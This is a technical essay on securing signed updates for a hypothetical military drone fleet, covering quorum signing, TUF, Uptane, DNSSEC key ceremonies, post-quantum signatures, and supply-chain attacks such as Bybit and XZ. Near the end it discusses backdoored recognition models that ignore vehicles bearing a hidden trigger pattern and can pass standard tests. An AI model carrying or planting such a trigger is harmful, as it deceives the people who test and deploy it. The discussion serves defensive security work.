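A quorum protects one key or set of keys, but an update system uses signatures for several kinds of statement, and some are more dangerous to forge than others. In August 2008 intruders got into the server that signed software for Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system. Fedora had no higher-level key that could authorize a replacement. Samuel and colleagues recount that it sent users the new key in a package signed with the old one, which the intruders might have stolen.

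Samuel and colleagues designed The Update Framework (TUF) to survive such intrusions. It divides signing among four roles, each with its own keys and quorum. The table uses the role names in TUF's current specification. Its last column follows the 2010 paper's analysis of an attacker who can also answer the drones' requests for updates.

| Role | What it signs | What an attacker gains from a quorum of its keys alone |
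|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of every role's keys and quorum | Complete control, because the attacker can appoint new signers |
| Targets | The list of genuine update files and their hashes | Nothing immediate |
| Snapshot | The list of which file lists are current and belong together | Nothing immediate |
| Timestamp | A frequent statement of which snapshot is newest | The ability to hide new updates until other signed lists expire |

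The roles limit the damage from stolen keys because a drone needs matching statements from several of them. An attacker with the targets keys could sign a list that includes a malicious file, but the drone would also need a current snapshot that includes that list and a current timestamp that points to that snapshot. An attacker with the timestamp and snapshot keys could present combinations of file lists that never existed together, but could not add a malicious file. To add one without the root keys, an attacker would need the keys for all three other roles.

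In practice this is less protection than it seems. The timestamp key is used so often that it has to be kept on a connected machine that signs automatically, and many projects keep the snapshot key the same way. An intruder who took over that machine would get both keys, and would then need only a quorum of the targets keys to send malicious updates to the fleet. The specification therefore bars automated keys from any role that units ultimately trust for the files they install. Samuel and colleagues recommend a quorum for the root and targets roles, even if only two keys out of two, and consider one key enough for each of the other roles. They also warn that keys stored together are only as secure as a single key, however many the quorum requires.

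The root keys are rarely used and can stay offline. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, an explanation from a project that helps developers sign software, describes a quorum of them as able to "elect" the keys in daily use. Choosing who holds the root keys is therefore the most important decision in the arrangement. If the vendor alone held them, it could remove the service and the civilian authority from the targets quorum whenever it liked.

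TUF also lets the targets role delegate part of its work. When Samuel and colleagues tried the framework on Python's public software library, which then held more than 8,000 packages, each developer got a role that could sign only that developer's package. In the drone fleet, the radio's maker could similarly sign only radio firmware. Unlike a quorum, delegation lets either party sign without the other, because the role that delegates keeps its own authority. A contract under which the vendor "delegates signing to the armed service" may therefore leave the vendor able to sign everything it could before.

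To avoid a shared root, the three bodies could each run a separate repository, a signed catalogue of updates with its own root keys. The drones would install a file only if enough of the repositories listed it. *go tuf*, a library for building TUF into other programs, already includes a client that checks for agreement among several repositories.

### Uptane's two repositories

Uptane adapts TUF to road vehicles, which contain many small computers from different suppliers. The manufacturer must decide which software is genuine and which version each vehicle should get. Uptane uses a separate repository for each decision.

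The image repository lists every genuine software image. People sign its important lists with offline keys, since the lists change only when there is new software. The director repository decides what each vehicle should install. Its keys are online, because it has to answer vehicles one by one. An update goes as follows:

1. The vehicle sends the director a signed report of the software on each of its computers.
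2. The director chooses an image for each computer and signs instructions for that vehicle.
3. The vehicle fetches the image repository's lists and looks for the same files.
4. It installs a file only if the name, size and hash match in both places.

An attacker who took over the director could withhold a fix or assign a genuine image to the wrong vehicle, subject to the vehicle's own rollback checks, but could not add malicious software, because the image repository would not list it. An attacker with only the image repository's keys could list a malicious file, but the director would not instruct any vehicle to install it. The weakest computers in a vehicle may check only the director's signature and rely on the vehicle's main computer to compare the two repositories, so an attacker who controlled both the director and the main computer could still install malicious software on them.

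Justin Cappos, one of Uptane's designers, argued in a talk reported by the Linux news site LWN that other update systems "give up everything" once an intruder succeeds. His example was a unit that trusts anything sent over a secure connection from the right server. The server has to store the key that proves its identity, so an intruder who breaks into it gets the key.

One carmaker usually runs both the image repository and the director, so Uptane protects drivers from an attacker who breaks into one of them but not from the carmaker. For the drone fleet, a quorum of the vendor and the civilian authority could control the image repository, while the armed service ran the director. If an enemy began jamming 200 drones, the service could send them an approved navigation filter within minutes and leave the other 1,800 unchanged. It could not install software that the other two had never approved.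 Even an update for only 12 drones would have to appear in the image repository, where all three bodies could examine it.

The service could still misuse genuine software. If the image repository listed a test version that lacked the boundary around the capital, the director could assign it to operational drones. The image quorum should therefore approve a version only if it would be acceptable on any drone the service might send it to, or if the approval names the individual test drones that may install it.

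### A quorum for AI chips

In *Part II*, the technical volume of a report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose a quorum for cases where the holders might be rival governments. They describe a small processor, attached to an AI chip, that would check whether the chip's work complied with agreed rules, such as a limit on the computing used to train a model. The processor would have to accept updates because the rules would need to change over time, but no government would want a rival to be able to rewrite the rules alone.

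The report proposes requiring valid signatures from several signers. The processor stores a list of authorised signers and a number *k*. When an update arrives, the processor computes the hash of the new firmware and goes through the attached signatures one at a time. It skips any from a signer who is unlisted or already counted, checks the rest, and accepts the update as soon as *k* are valid. The report includes about 20 lines of sample code for this, but the chip's physical security is a harder problem than counting signatures.

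Petrie and Aarne also note that it is much harder to prove that a party did not approve an update than to prove that it did. Anyone can check a signature on an update, but the party might also have signed a copy that nobody has produced. They think ruling this out would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the party's key. In the drone fleet, a civilian authority accused of secretly approving a targeted update would struggle to disprove the accusation unless its HSM kept a reliable record of everything it had signed.

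Chip owners might refuse an unwelcome rule, so the report suggests that each chip should need a fresh licence from time to time, and that the licence should state the oldest version it covers. A chip without a current licence would stop working. This would be dangerous for drones, because a body that withheld its approval could ground the fleet, whereas under an ordinary quorum it would only leave the fleet on old software. Drones cut off by jamming would also stop working when their licences ran out, even if every custodian wanted them to fly.

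### How much a quorum helps

To compare designs, we assume that each officer has a 5% chance of being compromised, meaning that an attacker controls the officer's approval, and a 10% chance of being unavailable when an update needs signing. For now, we also assume that one officer's compromise or absence doesn't change the chances for the others.

If each of *n* officers is compromised with probability *p*, the probability that at least *m* are is

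*P*(*m*, *n*, *p*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *m* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* officers out of *n*. An attacker can sign if at least *m* officers are compromised. Nobody can sign if at least *n* − *m* + 1 are unavailable, which has probability *P*(*n* − *m* + 1, *n*, *q*) when each is unavailable with probability *q*.

For a quorum of three out of five, the results are:

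- Compromise: 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12%.
- Blockage: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086, or 0.86%.

Both risks are far lower than with one officer. Each of the three bodies signs if two of its three officers agree. For one body, the chance of compromise is *c* = 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, and the chance of blockage is *u* = 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. The fleet's risks depend on how many bodies must sign.

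| Design | Chance that an attacker can sign | Chance that nobody can sign |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 5% | 10% |
| Any three of five officers | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| Any six of nine officers | 0.0001% | 0.83% |
| Three bodies, all required | *c*³ ≈ 0.00004% | 1 − (1 − *u*)³ ≈ 8.2% |
| Three bodies, any two sufficient | 3*c*²(1 − *c*) + *c*³ ≈ 0.016% | 3*u*²(1 − *u*) + *u*³ ≈ 0.23% |

Requiring all three bodies to sign makes a successful attack about 400 times less likely than accepting any two, but makes blockage about 35 times more likely. The chance of blockage would be 8.2%, so roughly one update in twelve would have to wait for an officer to return. Adding a deputy to each body as a fourth officer, with two signatures still enough, would cut that chance to 1.1% and raise the chance of compromise only to about 0.0003%.

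These figures are useful for comparing designs but are poor forecasts. Samuel and colleagues caution that the risk to a key "cannot be clearly quantified", and a small error in the assumed risk can greatly change the result. If each officer's chance of compromise were 10% instead of 5%, the risk under the all-three design would be almost 60 times higher.

### When one leader commands two of the bodies

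The officers in the table act independently, but real officers have superiors. Suppose the civilian authority is a ministry, so the country's leader commands both it and the armed service. Under the any-two design, one order to those bodies is enough to change the whole fleet. The leader doesn't have to corrupt four officers separately, because they may see obedience as their duty. Under the all-three design, that order isn't enough, because the vendor must also sign.

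Suppose there is a 1% chance that the leader gives such an order and both bodies obey. The risk under the any-two design then rises from 0.016% to about 1.02%, nearly all of it from the order. Under the all-three design, the order succeeds only if the vendor's officers are also compromised, so the total risk is about 0.007%, which is much higher than the table's figure but about 140 times lower than under the any-two design.

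The same dependence explains why the six-of-nine design is weaker than the table suggests. It protects well against thieves and is seldom blocked, but six officers can come from just two bodies, so a leader who commands two bodies has a quorum. A design meant to restrain institutions should require a minimum number of institutions to sign, as well as a minimum number of people. Samuel and colleagues provide for this in TUF by letting two roles share a responsibility, each with its own quorum and no keys in common.

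Requiring all three bodies to sign has a political drawback, because each of them gets a veto. The 8.2% in the table accounts for absent officers but not for a body that refuses to sign. A vendor might refuse during a payment dispute, or a civilian authority because it opposed a war.

If two of the bodies answer to the same leader, requiring both to sign gives no extra protection against that leader. The drones could instead require signatures from the remaining body and either of the other two. This design has a 0.01% chance of compromise and a 2.9% chance of blockage, and an order from the leader still isn't enough to get an update signed. But only the remaining body would have a veto. An armed service probably wouldn't give that veto to a vendor, and the government might be able to compel a vendor to sign. A body answerable to the legislature would be a better choice, if it had the engineers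 to do the work.

Officers can also fail together even if they have different commanders. If all nine used the same model of HSM, and that model had a 0.1% chance of a flaw that exposed every key, every design in the table would have a risk of at least 0.1%. That is about 2,600 times the calculated risk for the all-three design. Samuel and colleagues therefore recommend using different types of key, generated with different software. Blind signing is another weakness that all nine officers could share.

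### Different quorums for different updates

Petrie and Aarne suggest varying the number of signers required according to what an update changes. A change to the whole system might need a supermajority of signers, while a change to a setting within a fixed range might need fewer. A single quorum would have to be strict enough for the most dangerous update and still let the most urgent one be signed quickly.

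For the example fleet, any two of the three bodies could approve new maps or navigation settings, which are often urgent in war and cannot normally change who commands a drone. Changes to the drones' limits, such as the boundary around the capital, or to the list of control stations could require approval from all three. These changes are rarely urgent, so a delay would usually be acceptable.

The drone has to decide how many bodies must sign an update by what the update can change, not by its label. Suppose the service sent an urgent anti-jamming filter as a complete firmware image with only two signatures. The image could also contain a new list of control stations, so two bodies could make a change that is meant to require three. A faster procedure is safe only for files that the firmware treats as data, such as a table of filter settings, and whose values it checks against fixed ranges.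 A complete firmware image should need the strictest quorum for any change it could make, even if only one line is different.

New weights for the recognition model are harder to classify. They could make a drone mistake an ambulance for a tank, though they cannot rewrite the list of control stations. If the drones are armed, or choose routes according to what they recognise, the weights belong in the same class as the limits. For unarmed survey drones, two bodies may be enough to sign the weights.

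Changes to the quorum need at least as many approvals as the most protected update. If two of the three bodies could amend the list of signers, they could remove the third and then approve any update, which would make the all-three rule no stronger than an any-two rule.

Stopping an update can require fewer approvals than sending one. Each body might be able to pause distribution for 72 hours, after which two would have to agree to extend the pause. This would limit the number of drones that installed a harmful update, while a mistaken pause would normally delay an update by three days. The body that called a pause should not be able to call another for the same update, or it could block the update indefinitely.

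## Generating and guarding the keys

A quorum protects a fleet only if the officers' keys were sound when they were made and nobody has copied them since. The best-documented example of making and guarding such a key is the root key of DNSSEC. DNSSEC uses signatures to protect the domain name system (DNS), the directory that computers use to turn a name such as example.org into a numerical address. The public half of the root key is the trust anchor for computers around the world that check these signatures. ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, has looked after the key since 2010 through its IANA staff.

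### Who can reach the DNSSEC root key

ICANN keeps the key in HSMs at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. At each site, one safe contains the HSMs, and another contains locked boxes with the smart cards that activate them. Different employees know the combinations to the two safes. Each site also has seven volunteers from the internet's technical community, called crypto officers, who have the keys to the boxes. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* excludes people directly affiliated with ICANN and anyone affiliated with Verisign, the company that signs the directory itself.

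At least three of a site's crypto officers must attend before anyone can generate a key or sign with one. The minimum attendance in IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* is 13 people, including an outside auditor. ICANN tries to bring a fourth crypto officer in case one cannot act. Members of the public may ask to watch. ICANN broadcasts the ceremonies and, according to IANA's *DNSSEC Information*, publishes the scripts, audit logs and photographs.

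IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) puts the chance of a corrupt group large enough to use the key at less than one in a million, if 5% of the trusted people are dishonest. A rough calculation gives about one in three million. The chance that at least three of seven crypto officers are dishonest is 0.38%. They would also need a dishonest member from each of four pairs of staff: the administrators, the internal witnesses, and the controllers of each of the two safes. The chance that a pair contains at least one dishonest person is 9.75%, so the combined chance is 0.0038 × 0.0975⁴.

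But all four pairs work for the same organisation. If its managers ordered them to cooperate, only the volunteers could stop them, and the chance would return to 0.38%. The smart cards also stay in ICANN's building, where staff may force open a box if a volunteer loses the key. Cameras and sealed bags would make a break-in hard to hide but would not physically prevent it. In the drone fleet, the vendor, the armed service and the civilian authority should therefore each keep its officers' HSMs on its own premises.

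### The procedure from algorithm to trust anchor

The fleet's custodians could follow much the same order as IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), with some extra tests:

1. **Choose the algorithm.** It must stay secure for as long as the drones use the trust anchor, and their processors must be able to check its signatures.
2. **Inspect the HSM.** Staff compare the serial numbers of the device and its tamper-evident bag with numbers that the maker sent separately. They reseal the device, log the new bag's number, and check both again before use.
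3. **Generate the key before witnesses.** An administrator follows a written script and the HSM generates the key internally. The administrator reads out the fingerprint (hash) of the public key, and the witnesses write it down.
4. **Test the key.** Staff check the private key's strength and confirm that the public key they exported is the one the HSM generated.
5. **Make backups.** The HSM exports the private key only in encrypted form. ICANN makes two copies for each site.
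6. **Store them apart.** Couriers initial each package, should not travel as a group, and check the seals on arrival. Nobody uses the new key until its copies have reached every site.
7. **Record everything.** A witness logs each departure from the script, and video shows who handled what.
8. **Admit the public key to the fleet.** The manufacturer installs it as a trust anchor, and inspectors read it back from finished drones.

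Tests can rule out known faults in a key, but they can't prove that it is random, because a sound generator could produce any number. The custodians can confirm that an accredited laboratory has validated the HSM's random-number generator, search for private keys small enough to guess, and check a trial signature with another maker's software. They should also compare the witnesses' key fingerprint with the public key in every certificate, which would have exposed eMudhra's faulty keys on the day.

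The backup is an exception to the rule that an HSM never releases its key. ICANN encrypts its backup copies with a master key, which it has split among seven other volunteers. They keep their shares in safe deposit boxes or similar places, and any five of them can reconstruct the master key. A thief would need five shares and an encrypted copy.

When the 2,000 drones arrive, inspectors can look for wrong anchors by checking a random sample. If 20 drones had a wrong anchor, a sample of 300 would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them, and if only 12 did, the chance would be 86%. The inspectors should also try to install an update signed with the chip maker's published test key, which every drone should reject. Designers need to count the anchors before choosing a chip, since Medam and Bruce report that the security blocks in cars have a fixed number of key slots.

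### Offline root keys and online release keys

The DNSSEC root key is kept in a safe nearly all the time. Before each signing ceremony, Verisign sends ICANN the public keys it will use in the next calendar quarter, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). ICANN signs these with the root key, and Verisign can then sign the DNS root zone for three months without the root key.

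The drone fleet could use the same division. The offline root keys would sign a certificate that lets a release key sign updates for 90 days. If each ceremony occupied 13 people for a day, four a year would take 52 person-days. Signing weekly updates with the root keys instead would take 676 person-days a year, and an urgent fix would have to wait until enough people had assembled.

A release key in an HSM connected to the build system can sign within seconds at any hour, but an intruder in that system may be able to use it just as quickly. A compromise is to keep the HSM offline in a staffed room, where two officers would carry the file in and signing would take perhaps an hour. Short-lived certificates limit how long a thief can use a stolen release key, provided the drones have a clock they can trust, but these certificates also make updates depend on the next ceremony taking place on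 time.

A failed lock delayed an ICANN key ceremony in El Segundo in February 2020. Staff discovered during maintenance the day before that the lock on the safe containing the HSMs had failed, and a locksmith drilled for two days. According to a volunteer's account, APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), three crypto officers were able to stay, the minimum needed. Davies (2020), in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, named the Virginia site as a possible fallback, but that site has its own seven crypto officers, so ICANN would have had to summon three of them.

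The ceremony took place three days late, but 46 days still remained before the new signatures were needed, because ICANN's rules require at least 33 days between a ceremony and the quarter it covers. A fleet operator that left renewing its release certificate to the last day could not have issued updates until the safe was opened.

Two months later, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, ICANN signed for three quarters at once, and it did so again in February 2021, as IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* records. An armed service expecting war could also sign certificates in advance, but would have to lock them up. The list also shows that ICANN generated a new root key in 2023 and another in 2024 on a successor type of HSM. A root key can outlast the HSM model that holds it, so a buyer should ask how keys would move to the next model.

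### What an HSM cannot prevent

A hardware security module (HSM) keeps people from copying the key, but it can't distinguish a legitimate update from malware. It usually receives only the file's hash, which looks random whatever the file contains. Smart cards and passwords establish who is requesting a signature, and the HSM can require approval from several officers, limit how many signatures it produces, and log each one. None of these controls checks what the file would do, so if an intruder swapped the file after the officers had approved it, the HSM would sign the intruder's version.

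ICANN guards against a swapped file by checking the hash of Verisign's request through a separate channel. A Verisign representative known to the participants can read out the hash, in person or by telephone, for them to compare with the hash of the file they have. Officers signing drone updates could confirm in the same way that they have the file the vendor sent, if each calculated its hash on a separate computer.

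### Signatures that resist quantum computers

Every drone contains the public key, so an enemy who captured just one could use a powerful enough quantum computer to derive the signing key from that public key. Nobody is known to have such a computer. In *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a memorandum from the White House budget office, Vought (2026) says one may arrive in the coming decade. The National Security Agency (NSA) says experts disagree significantly about the timing.

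The danger quantum computers pose to a fleet depends on how long it stays in service. Drones bought in 2027 and flown for 20 years would still be checking signatures in 2047, so an enemy who got a quantum computer in 2040 might be able to forge their updates. The NSA treats firmware signing as especially urgent because many devices cannot change the algorithm they use to check signatures.

ICANN's choice of algorithm is a poor model for a drone whose trust anchor is burned into the chip and can't be changed later. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) would move the DNSSEC root from RSA to ECDSA, and both algorithms are vulnerable. ICANN can change algorithms again because it can send most of its users a new trust anchor over the internet.

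NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) permits American national security systems to sign firmware with three quantum-resistant methods, which are LMS, XMSS and the strongest version of ML-DSA, whose signatures are 4,627 bytes long. The NSA has not approved any threshold signature scheme for general use, which is another reason for a military fleet to give its officers separate keys.

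### The danger of reusing a one-time key

LMS and XMSS depend only on hash functions, which cryptographers have studied for decades. Each combines many one-time keys under a single public key. The HSM must count how many one-time keys it has used, a number called the state, because using one twice can let an attacker forge signatures.

In a toy hash-based signature scheme, the message is a number *d* from 0 to 15, and the private key is two random values, *a* and *b*. The public key is the result of hashing each value 15 times in succession. To sign *d*, the signer releases *a* hashed *d* times and *b* hashed 15 − *d* times. Anyone can check the signature by completing the 15 hashes for each value and comparing the results with the public key.

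If the signer signs 4, an attacker trying to sign 5 can hash the first part once more, but the second part would need one hash fewer, and nobody can undo a hash. If the signer then signs 10 with the same key, the attacker has *a* hashed 4 times and *b* hashed 5 times, which is enough to sign every number from 4 to 10, including five the signer never approved. Real schemes use dozens of such values to sign a file's hash, so a forger must try many variants of a malicious file before finding one whose hash can be signed with the exposed values.

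Ordinary backups can cause one-time keys to be reused. Suppose staff back up an HSM after it has used 100 one-time keys, and it fails after using 140. An HSM restored from that backup would start at key 101 and reuse keys for its next 40 signatures. Entrust's *NSA Announces Update to Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0* (2024) points out that organisations normally run HSMs in pairs with backed-up keys, which creates the same hazard.

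The NSA advises keeping both the signing and the count inside hardware, and says any backup process must prevent reuse. The testing laboratory atsec (2023) notes that the NIST standard for these schemes also requires hardware validated to Level 3 of the US standard FIPS 140-3. The NSA will not waive the hardware rule for signers that are themselves national security systems.

The simplest safe arrangement is to give each HSM its own LMS key and store all the public keys on the drones. If an HSM fails, its key is never restored, and the other HSMs keep signing. An LMS public key can be as small as 48 bytes, so spares take up little room.

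The number of one-time keys in an LMS key is fixed at generation. A set of 1,024 would last almost 20 years at one signature a week, but only 43 days at one an hour. LMS therefore suits root keys and occasional firmware releases. ML-DSA doesn't require signers to keep count, and the NSA considers it reasonable for those that need more signatures than one LMS key can provide or that work from several places.

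### Current American requirements

The dates come from two sets of rules. The NSA's rules apply to national security systems, which include weapons and equipment critical to military missions. The White House executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (22 June 2026) covers important civilian systems and federal contractors.

| Who or what | Requirement | Date |
|---|---|---|
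| New purchases for national security systems | Comply with the NSA's list of algorithms | From 1 January 2027 |
| Existing national security equipment that cannot support the list | Phase out | By 31 December 2030 |
| National security systems generally | Use the listed algorithms | By 31 December 2031 |
| High-value and high-impact civilian federal systems | Use quantum-resistant signatures | By 31 December 2031 |
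| Contractors covered by a planned procurement rule | Comply with NIST's standards, including the quantum-resistant ones | By 31 December 2030 |

The NSA allows exceptions to its dates. The contractor requirement depends on regulators, and the order gave them 180 days to publish a proposal. The military effort clearly includes drones, because a Department of War memorandum includes unmanned systems in its inventory of cryptography. GovCIO Media's *War Department Details Post-Quantum Cryptography Roadmap* reports departmental deadlines of 2030 for high-impact national security systems and 2031 for the broader force.

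The three bodies in the example could each follow their own rules and still choose incompatible algorithms. Under Vought's memorandum, civilian agencies may use SLH-DSA, which the NSA does not approve for any national security system. If the civilian authority generated its officers' keys for SLH-DSA, the armed service's drones could not accept them. The strongest version of ML-DSA avoids the problem because both sets of rules allow it.

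### Secrecy and wartime dispersal

An armed service can adopt most of ICANN's procedure unchanged, including the scripts, sealed bags, separate roles and duplicate sites. It can't safely publish its site addresses, ceremony dates or officers' names. The vendor and the civilian authority could instead send witnesses with security clearances, and inspectors could keep the video. The service can still publish each key's fingerprint, which does not help anyone find the private key.

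Bringing people together is harder in wartime. If each of seven officers has a 10% chance of being unavailable, the chance that fewer than three can attend is 0.02%. If war raised each officer's chance of being unavailable to 50%, the chance that fewer than three could attend would be 23%. Extra sites would make it easier for officers to reach one, but each would hold another copy of the key that a thief could steal. Separate keys work better in wartime because each officer can sign at a different base and send the signature over an ordinary link. Officers should not all keep their HSMs at the same headquarters, where one missile could destroy too many of them for the rest to form a quorum.

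### Evidence for an inspector

Outside auditors check ICANN's arrangements every year, and the holders of the backup shares must prove each year that they still have them. An inspector of the drone fleet should ask for at least the following.

| Evidence | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The HSM's validation certificate, and the maker's separate record of its serial and bag numbers | An unsuitable or substituted device |
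| The signed ceremony script, the log of exceptions and the unedited video | Improvised steps, or a key that passed through an ordinary computer |
| The fingerprint in the witnesses' own notes, compared with the certificates and a sample of drones | A key or trust anchor that someone replaced |
| The HSM's own count of signatures, compared with the list of approved updates | A signature that nobody approved |
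| For LMS or XMSS, the record of every backup and restoration | Reused one-time keys |
| The latest test of the backups and inventory of the shares | A backup that no longer works |
| The current access list, with dates of background checks and departures | Former staff who can still get in |
| Proof that staff destroyed retired HSMs and old backups | Forgotten copies of a key |

eMudhra's successful audits showed that documents alone are not enough. The inspector should choose a random message during the visit, have the HSM sign it, and check the signature against the public key read from a drone. The inspector should also test that public key for known weaknesses with software the custodians did not supply.

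## Deciding whether an update should be signed

Even if the signing keys are secure and divided among several officers, the officers can approve a harmful update if their screens show a harmless one. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of deceiving any one officer. If three officers examine an update on separate equipment, the chance of deceiving all three is one in a million. If all three rely on the same review website, the chance is 1% again, because the attacker only has to alter that website.

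### The Bybit theft

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept a large reserve of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. A program on the network would release the ether only if a quorum of at least three authorised people signed the transaction. They prepared and reviewed transactions on a website run by another company, Safe, before signing them.

On 21 February 2025 Bybit's signers approved what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own accounts. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) traces the attack to the computer of a developer at Safe, which intruders had taken over and used to alter the code of Safe's website. The altered site worked normally for other customers. When one of Bybit's signers opened the transfer, the site displayed it correctly but sent different data to be signed. It then restored the original details, so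 the next signer also saw a routine transfer. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that all the signers had seen the correct address, according to Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security*. CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability* reports that Safe and the investigators working with Bybit both blamed the altered website.

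The signers had in fact authorised replacing the program that controlled the reserve with the attackers' program, which let the attackers withdraw more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ether. Rivas and colleagues call it the largest cryptocurrency theft on record and attribute it to Lazarus, a North Korean state group. The drone fleet's officers would make a comparable mistake if they thought they were approving a new map but were replacing the trust anchor.

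A careful signer might have noticed that the code for the type of operation in the signing request had changed from 0 to 1, but most of the data around it was unreadable to a person. Bybit had also approved a legitimate transaction of the same type before, so even a signer who spotted the code might not have objected. The analysis recommends signing devices that display the contents in readable form, a simpler control program that cannot perform arbitrary operations, and a separate service that checks transactions against fixed rules.

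The drone fleet's officers could follow all three recommendations. Each body would use its own software to calculate the update's hash and list what the update changes. Separate software would reject any "map update" that contained anything except map data. The officers would then know that they had the same file and what type it was, but they would still need to check whether its contents were harmful.

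### Checks for conventional software

The most direct check is source review, in which engineers who did not write the change read it line by line, looking for mistakes and for code with no legitimate purpose. They can miss things, and the files they read may differ from the ones released. In 2024 someone using the name Jia Tan, who had spent over two years gaining the trust of a volunteer project, put a backdoor into XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many versions of Linux. The script that activated it was in the package released to users but not in the public source repository, so a reviewer who read only the repository would not have seen it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor after noticing that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual.

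A reproducible build shows whether the finished update came from the source code the reviewers read. The vendor gives the other bodies the source code, the exact build tools and the settings. Each compiles the update on its own machines and calculates the hash, and the officers sign only if the hashes match. Most software needs some preparation for this, because compilers often insert the build time or a folder name, which changes the hash. Debian, a version of Linux, has made most of its tens of thousands of packages reproducible.

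An independent rebuild from clean source would have exposed the SolarWinds malware. It would have exposed the XZ backdoor only if the builders had started from the repository, because rebuilding from the released package would have reproduced the backdoor. The builders also need tools from different suppliers where possible. The computer scientist Ken Thompson showed in 1984 that a corrupted compiler can insert a backdoor into programs it compiles, including later versions of itself, without leaving a trace in their source. If two builders used the same corrupted compiler, their hashes would match even though the update was harmful.

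A signed build record takes less work than a rebuild but gives weaker evidence. The build system signs a statement listing the source it used, the tools it ran and the hash of the output. A thief who stole the vendor's signing key and compiled malware outside the build system would have no such record to show the officers. An intruder inside the build system might be able to make it sign a false record, so the key for these records must be kept where the build process can't access it.

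The Pentagon has begun to require some of this evidence. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. Software teams must record which AI models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test code, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. Pentagon components must also protect their automated build systems as critical infrastructure, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*.

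A transparency log lets outsiders find out that somebody has signed an update. The operator can add entries to the log, but nobody can remove them without being detected. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains, and signs that final hash. Changing an old entry would change the final hash. In a log of 1,024 updates, ten hashes (320 bytes) are enough to prove that a particular update is listed, so a drone could require this proof before installing anything.

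To send a targeted update to 12 drones, an attacker would then have to enter it in the log, where the other bodies could find it. This safeguard works only if somebody compares the log with the list of approved releases. It also fails if a dishonest operator shows those 12 drones a different log from everyone else. To prevent this, the vendor, the armed service and the civilian authority could each sign the log's final hash, and the drones could require all three signatures.

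An enemy could learn from a public log how often the fleet received updates. The service could restrict the log to cleared inspectors, or publish only hashes of the updates, which would still reveal their timing but not their contents.

| Check | What it would have caught | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Source review | Harmful code that its author wrote into the files under review | SolarWinds, because the intruders changed a file during the build |
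| Independent rebuild | SolarWinds, and XZ if the builders used the repository | Harmful code in the source itself |
| Signed build record | Malware that a thief compiled elsewhere and signed with a stolen key | An intruder who controls the build system and its records |
| Transparency log | The altered ASUS program, if ASUS had compared the log with its own releases | A harmful update that everybody believes is genuine |

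### Signing a model

OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, publishes a format for signing AI models of any type and size. The signer's software calculates a hash of every file in the model's folder and lists the hashes in a manifest, which the signer then signs. The signature goes into a separate file that is distributed with the model. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, this file also contains the manifest. The recipient recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature.

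The manifest has to cover more than the weights. Suppose the example drones' recognition model outputs a number for each object, and a small text file lists 7 as "ambulance" and 8 as "tank". Somebody who swapped those two labels would make the drones identify ambulances as tanks and tanks as ambulances, without changing the weights. The swap would invalidate a signature on the whole manifest but not one on the weights alone.

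Signers can use an ordinary key pair, a certificate or Sigstore's method, in which they prove their identity by logging in to an account instead of guarding a long-term key. According to its package description, *model-signing 1.1.1* also supports devices that use PKCS #11, the standard interface to hardware security modules (HSMs). An HSM suits the drone fleet better than an online account, because anyone who took over the account could sign a model.

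OpenSSF notes that one team usually trains a model and another puts it into service. A signature lets the second team verify that it has received the first team's files, unaltered, but doesn't show how the model behaves. Reading the weights would not help much either, because retraining may change millions of numbers at once, so the signers have to rely on tests.

### Tying the tests to the file

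Testing protects the fleet only if the drones receive the tested file. Suppose the vendor gives the testers a full-precision model and, after it passes, compresses the weights to fit the drone's processor. The compressed model will usually behave much the same, but it is a different file with a different hash and may fail on some images the original recognised. The mistake is easy to make because both versions have the same name.

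The testers can prevent it by taking the model from the finished release package and signing a test report that contains:

- the hash of the model's manifest;
- the hash of the flight software and the type of processor that ran the model;
- the hash of the set of test images;
- the results, including every failure.

The officers' signing software would refuse a model unless its hash matched an approved report. In a proposal on GitHub, the user ralphbean describes similar records, signed and stored beside the model's signature, that show how developers built the model and which datasets and earlier models went into it.

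If a model makes no mistakes on *n* randomly chosen images, the officers can be 95% confident that its error rate on similar images is below about 3/*n*, or 0.03% for 10,000 images. But this limit applies only to images like those in the test. A model trained to ignore any vehicle with a particular pattern on its roof could still pass perfectly if none of the 10,000 images contained that pattern.

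### Finding deliberately hidden behaviour

No test can find every hidden trigger of this type. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove two results in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), each under different assumptions about what the tester can see.

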